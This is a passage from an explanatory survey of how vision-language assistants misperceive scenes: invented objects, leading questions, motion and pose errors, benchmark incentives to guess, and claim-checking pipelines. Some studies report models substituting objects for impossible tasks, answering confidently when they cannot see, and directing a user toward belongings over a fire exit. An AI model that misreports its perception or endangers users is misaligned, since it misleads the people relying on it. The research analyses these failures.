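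Turning off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode lowered its hallucination rate for contradictions in VirtualHome from 36.0% to 18.4%. This is one model in one test, but it shows that a model can use extra reasoning to attempt an impossible task instead of recognizing that it is impossible.

Hallucination rates also depended on the simulator. BEHAVIOR's instructions mostly spell out simple moves, such as putting a modem under a table, while VirtualHome's include tasks like writing an email, where the model must infer which objects are involved. In BEHAVIOR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash hallucinated no objects under contradiction, but GPT-4o's rate was 31.9%.

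A plan can also be wrong without inventing any objects. When a model had to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, it turned on the shower. In another plan, the model replaced a missing cat with a pair of trousers to pick up and hold. Every object in these plans was present, so they would get a perfect score on CHAIR.

In a smaller test with distractors, three vision-language models received the scene as a picture, as text or as both. They included the absent object in 32% to 47% of cases with the picture alone, 30% to 41% with the text alone and 24% to 36% with both, so replacing the picture with an exact list made only a modest difference. Telling a model which objects it had invented and asking for a new plan sometimes helped more. This cut Llama 3 8B's rate for contradictions from 38.5% to 17.2%, but Gemma 2 9B's only from 52.6% to 38.2%.

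All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to late-2026 assistants. But the test shows that a planner given an accurate description of a scene can still add objects to it.

### Leading questions about first-person video

An ordinary question can contain a false assumption, just as an instruction to use a missing washing machine does. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with questions of this kind about more than 1,400 first-person videos of cooking, painting, assembling furniture and walking through cities. It has 8,000 questions and misleads models in three ways.

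They planted false assumptions, for example by changing "Where did the person leave their keys?" to "Why did the person leave their hat?" when the video contained no hat. They also asked whether the wearer had handled an object that was in the scene but untouched, and described real events in the wrong order. The last two methods are especially relevant to task progress, because a bottle of oil on the counter makes it plausible that the cook has already used it.

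People answered 86.1% of the questions correctly. The best of the ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 59.4%, and GPT-4o scored 58.8%. A model with half a billion parameters scored 58.1%, the same as a version 14 times its size. On questions with planted assumptions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 53.9% and GPT-4o scored 54.2%, lower than on the other two types of question. The models' scores are poor, since many of the questions have only two possible answers.

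When Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model, MiniCPM, answered yes-or-no questions incorrectly, they said yes much more often than no. They may tend to agree with whatever the question implies. But the design of a test can also produce this pattern, because when the correct answer to a trick question is no, the only possible mistake is yes. A fair estimate of the bias requires comparing the error rates on equal numbers of questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no.

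Seth and colleagues also examined 1,000 wrong answers by hand. They attributed 48.6% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes and 43.7% of MiniCPM's to perception, and much of the rest to faulty logic or to misunderstanding a procedure. The perception category is broad. A model that explains why someone left a hat behind may have mistaken a cap-shaped bag for a hat, or it may have assumed there was a hat because the question mentioned one. Both errors can produce the same answer, so developers can't tell from these figures how much sharper video would help.

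It helps users to ask an assistant open questions where possible. "What have I added so far?" is less leading than "Have I added the salt?", though people naturally ask the second while cooking.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

The language prior helps explain which object a model invents, but not why the model names an object at all when it could say that it can't tell. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers' tests reward guessing. Their argument covers both a model's initial training on text and how developers later improve and select models.

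In initial training, a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in that text is true. They compare writing a true statement with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and false ones, and derive this lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the sorting error rate is how often the model's probabilities would misclassify statements when half are valid and half are false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which initial training tends to keep small. For someone's birthday, there are 364 false dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is also small. If the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it has to get many of them wrong.

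A model is especially likely to get a fact wrong if it appears only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining.

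Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline.

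In a follow-up in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how ordinary scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions, first on their own and then with a consistency check. With the check, the model wrote two answers, compared them and declined if they disagreed. The net score takes off one point for each wrong answer:

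| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with check | Net score alone | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its net score. A company that chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the check each time.

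The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the models' guessing it caused. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the argument, states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" even though most of them encourage guessing.

### How far guessing explains errors of perception

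The experiments in *Nature* used only written questions about facts, so extending their results to cameras is an inference, though some evidence is consistent with it. In the two-week diary study of blind and low-vision users, the app tended to answer confidently when text was illegible. In DriveBench, GPT-4o became more cautious when the damage was mentioned, and it lost accuracy because the benchmark gives no credit for caution, even when caution is sensible. Humanity's First Exam and HumanSightBench also give no credit for declining to answer.

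The birthday argument applies only partly here. No training text records what is on a particular desk this morning, so the desk's contents are like a fact missing from the model's training data. But an assistant with a camera has evidence about the desk in its input, and a sharp picture can show what is there. The comparison with birthdays is close only when the picture is blurred, missing or too small, and the model must rely on what is typically found on desks.

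Guessing also explains little about errors where the model isn't uncertain. Kalai and colleagues attribute some mistakes to a poor model, meaning one whose design or training doesn't suit the task. In their letter-counting example, DeepSeek-V3 answered in ten trials that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. Image encoders, which divide a picture into patches, may cause similar trouble with counts and fine print. If encoding a patch loses the difference between 100 mg and 200 mg, a penalty for wrong answers can't restore the digit and can at best teach the model to decline to answer.

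A consistency check has the same limit: the models that read "cirto" as "grito" on every try would have passed it.

Guessing under uncertainty explains HEAL's results even less well, because the list of objects showed clearly that the washing machine was missing. A broader version of the incentive argument might apply, in which models get little practice in refusing impossible tasks because developers mostly reward them for completing tasks. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise point out that most models are optimised to complete tasks under ideal conditions. Neither group tested whether different rewards would change the result.

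Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was markedly lower than when they left the image out without comment. If the invented descriptions were simply the model's best guesses, telling it to guess should not have made its answers worse. The researchers suggest that the two prompts put the model into different modes of answering. A more modest explanation is that mentioning the missing image made the model more cautious in general. The comparison covers only one model, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

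Developers could separate guesses from misreadings by asking a model about the same photographs twice. The first time, wrong answers carry no penalty. The second time, the prompt says that a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, so answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. False answers that change to "I can't tell" were probably guesses. Those that remain are errors the model makes with high confidence, and a warning in the prompt is unlikely to remove them.

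## Why does a model misjudge location, movement and pose?

A single picture can show that a room contains no washing machine, but not that the person wearing the camera has just walked ten metres and turned left, because movement appears only as a difference between pictures. Answering questions about location, movement and direction therefore requires a kind of measurement that naming objects doesn't. Vision-language models are much worse at this than people, and often worse than older geometry programs.

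### What "where am I, and which way am I facing?" requires

To keep track of a moving camera, a program has to estimate two things between each frame and the next: how the camera rotated, and how far and in which direction it moved (its translation). The program then adds up the changes:

R(*k*) = R(*k* − 1) × ΔR(*k*)

p(*k*) = p(*k* − 1) + R(*k* − 1) × t(*k*)

Here R(*k*) is the camera's orientation at frame *k* and p(*k*) is its position. ΔR(*k*) is the rotation since the previous frame. The movement since that frame, t(*k*), is measured along the camera's own axes, in metres forward and to the right. Multiplying t(*k*) by the orientation converts it into fixed directions such as north and west. Researchers who study human and animal navigation call this running total "path integration".

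Mistakes carry forward into later position estimates. If a program overestimates one turn by 10 degrees and the wearer then walks 50 metres, the estimated position ends up nearly nine metres to one side of the true one, even if every other measurement is perfect.

Rotation and translation change a picture in different ways. Near the middle of the frame, the shifts in pixels are roughly

shift from rotation = *f* × tan(angle turned)

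shift from a sideways step = *f* × length of step / distance to object

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 500, turning the camera by 10 degrees shifts everything by about 88 pixels, near or far. A half-metre step to the side shifts a chair two metres away by 125 pixels, but a wall 20 metres away by only about 12. A program can separate the two kinds of movement by comparing near objects with far ones. It can't get absolute distances from a single moving camera this way, because a scene twice as large and a step twice as long would produce the same pictures.

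### A straight walk reported as a turn

Suppose someone wearing smart glasses walks north along a corridor for six seconds at one metre a second. After three metres they turn their head 60 degrees to the left to look at a noticeboard, and keep walking north. From then on, each metre they walk is half a metre forward and 0.87 metres to the right along the camera's axes. The formula converts this back to one metre north, so the wearer's calculated final position is six metres north of the start.

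A model may instead assume that the camera always travels the way it points. It places the last three metres along a line 60 degrees to the left of north. This puts the wearer 4.5 metres north and 2.6 metres west of the start, which is three metres from the true position. The model reports that the wearer turned left. If the wearer asks the way to the lift at the end of the corridor, it may tell them to turn right, which would lead them into the wall.

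The video contains the evidence needed to avoid this mistake. While the wearer looks at the noticeboard, nearby doors slide across the picture from right to left. If the wearer had changed direction, nearby things would spread outwards from the middle of the picture instead. A rotation sensor in the glasses wouldn't be enough on its own to distinguish a head turn from a body turn, since it would register 60 degrees in either case.

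*SAW-BENCH* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) used second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film a straight walk with a steady head, the same walk with frequent glances left and right, and a zigzag walk. Google's Gemini 3 Flash called the straight walk with glances a zigzag in 60.0% of cases, and the open model Qwen3-VL 235B did so in 53.3%. A language prior explains this error poorly, because it would favor a straight walk, which is far more common. The models' explanations show that they detected the head turns but interpreted them as changes in the walker's path.

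### How far models fall short of people

The full SAW-Bench test has 2,071 multiple-choice questions about 786 videos, all recorded with the same glasses. Li and colleagues tested 23 models. The table compares the best one with two graduate students, with GPT-5.2 answering from the text of the questions alone, and with random choice:

| What the question asks | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Text only | Random |
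|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where in the place the wearer is | 94.0% | 48.5% | 38.0% | 34.0% |
| How the start and end points lie relative to each other | 89.4% | 41.1% | 23.0% | 25.9% |
| What shape the route had | 97.6% | 64.8% | 36.6% | 21.4% |
| How to get back to the start | 93.0% | 61.6% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| What changed in the scene | 88.5% | 66.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Whether an action is physically possible | 79.0% | 71.0% | 54.3% | 56.2% |
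| All questions | 91.55% | 53.89% | 31.34% | 27.49% |

The text-only score is close to chance, so a model can guess much less from the wording of the questions than it could in the DriveBench traffic test, though route shape is a partial exception. GPT-5.2 also scored 31.34% when it first wrote a general description of each video and answered from that. An assistant that stores only such descriptions to save image tokens would therefore lose most of what it needs to answer these questions later.

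The students had unlimited time, but an assistant in use does not. However, the researchers discarded and refilmed videos with very rapid head movement, so everyday recordings may be harder than the test.

Accuracy also fell as routes became more complicated. These are the scores for questions relating the start of a walk to its end:

| | Straight | One turn | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
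| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.3% | 70.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 39.7% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 90.0% | 8.6% | 27.9% |

If each turn had reduced Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by the same proportion, its accuracy after two turns would have been about 68%. The much larger drop suggests that it has trouble combining turns as well as detecting them. Qwen3-VL seems to favour one answer that happens to suit straight walks, since a model that followed the route would not fall from 90% to well below chance after one turn. The straight-walk scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so there were probably only about 30 straight-walk questions, and small differences between those scores mean little.

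Models also tended to treat things outside the picture as absent. When the camera reached an object late in a video, they often concluded that it had just appeared, although it could have been there all along. A wearer who asks whether someone has moved a bag may get a false answer because the camera was pointing elsewhere earlier. Li and colleagues found no consistent difference in difficulty between large outdoor spaces and rooms, although they had expected outdoor spaces to be harder. Rooms are smaller, but they hold more objects in more complicated arrangements.

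The models in SAW-Bench date from early 2026 or before. *EGOPASS-BENCH* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer models with 2,201 questions about 284 short clips from the same type of glasses. It separates two skills that matter in the corridor example. The first is telling whether the wearer changed position at all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 86.1% of the time, close to the 89.9% that people scored. The second is telling whether the head or the path turned, in which direction and in what order. On this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 43.9%, against 83.3% for people. The best of the 14 model configurations, Gemma 4 31B with video input, reached 55.0%.

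Part of this gap may come from the input. Half the clips last 2.5 seconds or less, and GPT-6 Astra received about two frames a second, so a quick glance could fall between frames. But the input can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on turning than Gemini 3.8 Flash when given the same frames.

A model can also identify how something moves but misjudge what the movement means for the wearer. In one clip, a pedestrian comes closer but steps aside, which clears the way. Six of eight models answered that the pedestrian now needed more attention. Wang and colleagues also included 72 questions whose correct answer was that the video didn't contain enough evidence. Nine of the 14 configurations got none of these right, and the best got eight.

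### Two photographs and one movement

A model can make mistakes at many points in a long video. *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to two photographs of a room and asks the model to choose which of two descriptions matches the camera's movement between them.

In the main test, the camera moves around an object while keeping it in the middle of the picture, as when someone steps right around a table and turns left to keep watching a cake. The step shifts the cake left in the picture, and the turn shifts it back to the middle. Only the things in front of and behind the cake reveal the movement, so following the most prominent object doesn't help a model detect it.

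The researchers used the macro F1 score, which averages performance over the two possible answers and is 0.50 for random guessing. On two sets of indoor photographs, the results were:

| | 7 Scenes | ScanNet |
|---|---|---|
| LoFTR, a point-matching program | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| SIFT, an older point-matching program | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Other vision-language models | 0.35–0.51 | 0.35–0.51 |

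People scored 0.91 on a sample of 40 pairs from both sets. The matching programs find the same points in both photographs, such as the corner of a picture frame. A further calculation then searches for a rotation and a direction of travel that fit as many matches as possible, and ignores the rest. This works less well when the two viewpoints are far apart, because fewer points match. SIFT, one of the matching programs, did slightly worse than GPT-5 on ScanNet.

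The researchers swapped the two photographs, which reversed the correct answer. GPT-5 reversed its own answer only 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so its judgment of the movement depended only weakly on which photograph came first.

GPT-5 did much better when the camera made only one kind of movement, averaging 0.90, but it scored 0.46 on roll, where the camera tilts to one side. Moving the camera up, down or sideways shifts the whole picture in one direction, and a model can identify the movement from that shift. This cue is missing when the camera rolls, which rotates the picture about its centre, or moves forward, which enlarges it.

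Deng and colleagues then looked for the step where models fail. Most current models can say whether one object is left or right of another in a single photograph, and GPT-5 gets 98% of such questions right. Many fail when they have to compare an object's position across two photographs. Most misjudged the camera's movement even when the researchers told them how an object had moved in the picture, so poor perception alone can't explain the errors. The models didn't apply the rule that if a stationary object shifts to the left, the camera has moved or turned to the right. When the researchers added this rule to the prompt, GPT-5's answers were nearly perfect.

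### Replacing the video with measurements

A model can answer a question about movement wrongly because it misread the video or because it reasoned badly about a movement it read correctly. One way to tell which is to describe the movement in text and ask the same question again. If the answer is still wrong, the model's reasoning is faulty. If the answer is now right, the model could reason about the movement but hadn't extracted it from the frames.

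Schäfer, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EgoDyn-Bench*, did this for driving with more than 20 models. They used 1,000 three-second clips, half from real roads and half from a simulator, and asked 14 questions about each. A car's camera is fixed, so the models had no head turns to confuse with changes of direction.

No person wrote the answers. A program calculated them from the vehicle's recorded speed, acceleration, rate of turn and heading, using fixed thresholds. For example, the car counts as turning if its rate of turn exceeds about 2.3 degrees a second, and as stopped if its speed stays below half a metre a second. The main measure is balanced accuracy:

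balanced accuracy = average, over the possible answers, of the share of cases with that answer that the model gets right

If 80% of the clips for a three-option question show a car going straight, a model that always outputs "straight" has an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 33%.

Geometry programs could attempt only six of the questions, such as whether the car turned or sped up. Random guessing would average about 44% on these six.

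| Method | Balanced accuracy on six questions |
|---|---|
| Visual odometry | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.6% |
| RAFT (learned optical flow) | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.1% |
| TartanVO (learned visual odometry) | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.3% |
| Classical optical flow | 47.0% |

The visual odometry program tracks up to 800 points and applies hand-written rules to the results. It has no learned parts, yet it beat every language model in the comparison, which none of the other geometry programs did. Classical optical flow, which measures how brightness patterns move across the picture, came last. The result supports one well-suited method, but geometry programs as a group had more mixed results than the paper's summary suggests.

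On all 14 questions the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 47.0%. Schäfer and colleagues then varied the input to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model:

| Input | Balanced accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|
| Question only | 33.5% |
| One frame | 37.0% |
| Ten frames in order | 38.9% |
| Ten frames shuffled | 39.0% |
| Summary of the motion as text, no frames | 59.6% |
| Ten frames and the summary | 54.7% |
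| Ten frames and a list of positions | 46.6% |
| Ten frames and a time series of speed, acceleration and turning | 62.2% |

The model did hardly any better with ten frames than with one, and tripling the number of frames raised the score by only 0.4 points. Shuffling the frames made no difference, so the model made almost no use of the order of events, which it needs to tell speeding up from slowing down.

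Supplying the motion as text raised the score by more than 20 points. Adding frames to the same text summary lowered it by 4.9 points. The paper reports that frames bring a small gain of 2.6 points, but that figure compares a summary without frames to a time series with frames, so the gain may come entirely from the time series.

The type of text affected the model's accuracy. Given a list of positions, the model had to calculate speed and acceleration from the differences, which it did poorly. The summary contained maximum and average values but not their order. On questions about timing, such as which half of the clip contained the highest speed, the model scored 43.4% with frames and the summary, and 76.7% with frames and the time series.

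Text restored only part of the lost accuracy, and even with the time series, the model got about 30% of its answers wrong. Besides faulty reasoning, two likely reasons are that the researchers didn't tell the models the thresholds and that the thresholds differed between questions. Braking harder than 1.59 metres per second squared counts as "emergency" in one question, while another sets its emergency limit at 3.92, so a model could know the car's exact deceleration and still choose the wrong word. Some of the text, however, nearly gives the answer away. The summary lists the total change of heading, so a model can work out whether the heading changed by more than 15 degrees with a unit conversion and little understanding of motion.

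The results also fit those from the pairs of photographs. Answering a question about movement takes three steps: finding how things shifted in the picture, inferring how the camera moved, and describing that movement. Most models still failed when Deng and colleagues supplied the first step, but scores rose sharply when Schäfer and colleagues supplied the first two. Inferring the camera's movement from shifts in the picture therefore seems to be a weak point in its own right, although the two studies used different models and scenes.

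Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, found a similar gap between text and images for turns. When a written story listed a character's turns, GPT-5 gave the final direction correctly in 82% to 100% of trials, depending on the version. When shown five frames from a walk, it identified the direction of the turn in 64% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 98% with text and 51% with frames. Many models favoured the answer "right".

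### Answers that agree with each other and are still wrong

A developer might hope to catch such errors by checking whether a model's answers contradict one another. EgoDyn-Bench includes ten rules for this, each of the form "if A, then B":

- If the heading changed by more than 15 degrees, the car was not going straight.
- If the car was stopped, its average speed was low.
- If the car was stopped, it was not accelerating.
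- If the car was in stop-and-go traffic, it was not stopped throughout.

The printed formula for the consistency score is

consistency = average over clips of (1 if the answers break no rule, otherwise 0) × (number of rules that apply / 10)

A rule applies only when the model's answers meet its "if" part, so the weighting is meant to stop a model from scoring well by avoiding definite answers. Under the printed formula, the consistency score can't exceed the average share of rules that apply. But Qwen3-VL-8B's reported consistency is 97.9% and its share is 84.6%, so the researchers probably divided by that share when they calculated the results.

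The model's answers almost never contradicted one another, but its balanced accuracy was 38.9%. Even with a single frame, its consistency was 97.4%. The visual odometry program was more accurate on the questions it could attempt, but its consistency was only 48.0%. If a car turns right, a model might answer that it went straight, kept its heading and felt no strong sideways force. All three answers are false but satisfy every consistency rule, so checking whether a model's answers agree is a poor substitute for measuring the car's movement.

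### Recognising a place and measuring a position

An assistant can also work out where it is without tracking movement, by recognising the place or by reading a position sensor. It can recognise a place from the signs, buildings and furniture in a picture, but this fails where places look alike. A satellite receiver doesn't depend on appearance, but its error may be larger than the distance that matters.

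Ideally, an assistant would combine them:

P(place | picture, reading) ∝ P(place) × P(picture | place) × P(reading | place)

Checking a picture against a sensor assumes that the two go wrong independently. Suppose two branches of a coffee chain are 400 metres apart and identical inside. The picture fits both equally well, so a model that relies on it will name whichever branch its training makes more likely, perhaps the one that more people write about. A satellite fix accurate to 10 metres can tell them apart. If two railway platforms are 10 metres apart under a roof, however, the fix may be off by 30 metres and fit both, so a legible platform number in the picture is better evidence. Neither method shows which way the wearer is facing, unless the picture includes a landmark in a known direction or the device has a compass.

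Inside a building, a model's expectations about rooms can conflict with what the camera has recorded. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools during an evacuation alarm. Each model controlled a robot and had to explore the rooms, record what was in them and choose the safest one for people to gather in, considering hazards, access, space and the need to keep corridors clear. At every step, the model received a picture and the robot's position and heading relative to the starting point.

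Room names usually match their contents, so a model could make a sensible choice using either. To find out which it used, the researchers swapped the chosen room's name with the name of a different type of room and repeated the final decision. They left the recorded objects, the doors and the picture unchanged. A model that relied on objects would choose the same room again, while one that relied on names would choose the room that now had the original name.

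Models with downloadable weights moved to the room that now had the chosen name in 33% of runs, and closed models did so in 22%. When the researchers repeated the question without swapping anything, the figures were 9% and 5%. The effect was statistically significant for seven of the 11 models, and only Gemini 4 Argon showed no effect. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, cites a related experiment in which ten vision-language models relied on text far more than on the image when the two conflicted.

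Room names weren't the only influence on the models' choices. When the researchers labelled every room "Other", downloadable models kept their original choice in 65% of runs and closed models in 73%, compared with 75% and 77% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. The models could therefore use the recorded objects when no name contradicted them. Following a name can also be reasonable, since a room called "kitchen" may well contain a stove that the robot hasn't seen, but the name should count for less once the robot has looked around the room.

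A model that is given its position depends on the sensor that reports it. La Malfa and colleagues added realistic errors to the robot's movements and reported position, so that the position slowly drifted. Among the closed models, errors in placing objects grew by about 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and by 60% for Gemini 4 Argon, which otherwise made the best maps. Gemini 4 Argon also visited nearly every room, yet at least 36% of the checkable claims in its explanations contradicted its observations or the building's layout. To limit costs, the researchers had switched off or reduced the closed models' reasoning, which may have made some of these results worse.

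An assistant can also be given the layout and still send someone the wrong way. Han and colleagues described a fire to several models in text, including what lay in each direction, and added that the user's important thesis materials were in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash directed the user towards the documents instead of the exit in 32 of 100 trials, while GPT-5 chose the exit every time. A camera or position sensor would not have prevented this error, because the model prioritized the documents over the exit.

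### The position of a human body

Pose also includes the arrangement of a person's limbs, and a flat picture doesn't show all of it. If someone holds an arm out to the side and bends the forearm 60 degrees towards the camera, the forearm still lines up with the upper arm in the picture but looks half as long. An assistant that reports "your left arm is straight" has missed the bend. A second camera, a depth sensor or a motion sensor on the wrist could detect it.

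With three-dimensional positions for the joints, the angle is easy to calculate. If **u** is the arrow from the elbow to the shoulder and **v** the arrow from the elbow to the wrist, then

cos(elbow angle) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| × |**v**|)

A straight arm gives 180 degrees and the bent arm in the example gives 120. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimated joint positions, and it doesn't determine whether a bend is a fault in the exercise.

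*FormCoach* (Zuo, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can judge exercise technique without such calculations. Each model received two short videos of the same exercise, one of a user and one of an expert, and had to suggest a correction in no more than 15 words. Human experts had written a correction for each of the 1,700 video pairs, which covered 22 exercises.

GPT-4.1 then rated the suggestions against the experts' corrections. It scored its own suggestions highest for accuracy, at 58.2%, and judged that 74.3% of them mentioned a fault that wasn't there. Claude Opus 4 scored 49.6% and mentioned nonexistent faults in 82.8% of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 43.8% and did so in 97.3%.

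The accuracy scores come from ratings between 1 and 5, so GPT-4.1's 58.2% is not the share of faults it found. If the percentage is the average rating divided by five, 58.2% corresponds to an average of 2.9, and a model that missed every fault would still score 20%. The rates of invented faults may be too high, because an expert limited to one short correction could leave out a second, real fault, and the judge might then count a model's mention of it as invented. The instructions also asked for a correction every time, which gave models little opportunity to say that the movement looked fine. The judge was also one of the models being tested, which makes the results less certain, especially GPT-4.1's lead.

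The most recognisable kind of error is generic advice. For one squat, the expert advised placing the feet wider and pushing the knees outwards, and GPT-4.1 said much the same. Another model told the user to keep a straight back and an engaged core, which is common advice for any squat. A model could produce it from a language prior without looking closely at this person's knees.

Accuracy was highest for simple upper-body movements such as shrugs, where the camera has a clear view of the joints. It was lowest for burpees, mule kicks and barbell pull-ups, in which limbs hide one another and the body changes position quickly. The cameras in this test faced the person exercising. Smart glasses would add a difficulty, because a camera on the wearer's face rarely has their back, hips or knees in view during a squat.

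These models date from 2025 or earlier, but their advice was already easy to believe. GPT-4.1 gave its own suggestions a score of 94.4% for being clear and specific enough to act on, far higher than their accuracy.

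## How is a draft answer checked against object detectors?

Most research on checking a draft answer before the user hears it concerns claims that an object is present.

### From sensors to a spoken reply

A full check follows this order:

1. Sensors record the scene.
2. Specialised programs turn the recordings into a measured state, such as a list of detected objects, label text and movements, each with a time.
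3. The vision-language model writes a draft answer, which the assistant holds back.
4. A language model or a simpler text parser splits the draft into claims.
5. Each claim goes to a checker for its kind: an object detector for presence, a text recogniser for labels, a position or motion program for location and pose, and a record of events for task progress.
6. A decision rule passes, corrects or withholds the answer.
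7. The assistant gives the user the resulting message.

Most published systems implement only part of this sequence.

Suppose someone wearing smart glasses looks at two brown bottles on a shelf and asks, "Which of these bottles is the cough syrup?" The draft answer is "The cough syrup is the bottle on the left, next to the measuring spoon." It contains three claims (the scores are made up):

| Claim | Checker | Evidence | Verdict |
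|---|---|---|---|
| A bottle is on the left | Object detector | Box on the left, score 0.62 | Supported |
| A measuring spoon is next to it | Object detector | Best box scores 0.09 | Unsupported |
| The left bottle is cough syrup | Text recogniser | Left label reads "antiseptic mouthwash", right label reads "cough syrup" | Contradicted |

The assistant removes the spoon from its draft, changes "left" to "right" and replies, "The cough syrup is the bottle on the right." If neither label were legible, it would have to withhold the answer. If it had used only an object detector, it would have corrected the harmless mistake about the spoon but still sent the wearer to the mouthwash.

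### Splitting the answer into claims

A claim that the splitting step misses never gets checked. To measure how often this happens, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, had GPT-4.1 split texts into claims and compared its lists with lists people had written for 300 samples. The model's lists covered 96% of the human claims for images and 92% for video. On average, image captions contained 4.2 claims and video descriptions contained 5.6.

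Splitting also made the checks more accurate. The OmniHallu system sends claims about objects to a detector, and claims about attributes, relations and events to three vision-language models that vote. It flagged 81% of the false claims in image captions, and 85% of its flags were correct. Its macro F1 score was 83.0 out of 100, but only 75.0 without the splitting step. These results may be somewhat too high or too low, depending on the caption, because the three voting models had written most of the captions they judged.

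Developers can choose to extract too many claims rather than too few. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) instructs a model to extract anything that might be a claim and to quote the shortest possible piece of text for each one. Extracting this broadly catches more errors, but it also sends phrases that contain no claim to the checker.

Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, studied such phrases using 25,497 mentions of objects in captions by five models. They describe four ways to name an object without asserting that it is there:

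- Purpose: "a bench for people to sit on" mentions people but doesn't place any in the scene.
- Depiction: "a painting of a ship" describes a painting.
- Negation: "no cars are visible" denies that there are cars.
- Hedging: "possibly a remote control" leaves the matter open.

The researchers tested a dozen programs for detecting hallucinations, most of which use a model's internal signals. They set each program to flag 10% of the mentions that were both asserted and true. The programs then flagged between 14% and 80% of the non-assertive mentions, excluding one program that scores whole images and can't distinguish between mentions. An object detector would have the same problem if the extraction step turned "a bench for people" into a search for people.

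The problem also distorts CHAIR, the common measure of invented objects in captions, which counted about half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. Such mentions made up 28% to 37% of the objects CHAIR counted as invented for the four newer models, but only about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. A developer could improve a new model's CHAIR score by making it say "possibly" less often, even though users need it to express uncertainty.

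A text-only filter can remove these mentions before the check. Hsu and colleagues' filter caught 62% to 69% of them. It also wrongly removed 2% to 4% of the newer models' real hallucinations, which would then go unchecked. This is likely because these models word the two kinds of mention similarly. Hedged mentions were the hardest to separate.

An assistant should probably treat hedged and negated mentions of objects differently from how a caption benchmark does. "That may be the cough syrup" needs a check despite the hedge, because the wearer might still drink from the bottle. "There is no cough syrup here" also needs a check, but here detecting a matching bottle would be evidence against the claim.

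### Checking an object claim

Once the assistant has a list of claims, it can check the presence of each object as follows:

1. Retrieve the frame from which the model wrote the draft. A newer frame answers a different question, whether the claim is still true.
2. Turn the claim into a short query, such as "measuring spoon", and perhaps add other wordings.
3. Give the frame and the query to an open-vocabulary detector, which returns boxes and a score for how well each box matches the words.
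4. Merge boxes that cover the same object.
5. Compare the best score with a threshold. If the claim includes a number or a position, compare the number or position of the boxes too.
6. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.
7. Delete or correct the faulty words, then check the new sentence in the same way.

To decide whether two boxes cover the same object, programs usually calculate their intersection over union:

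overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0.

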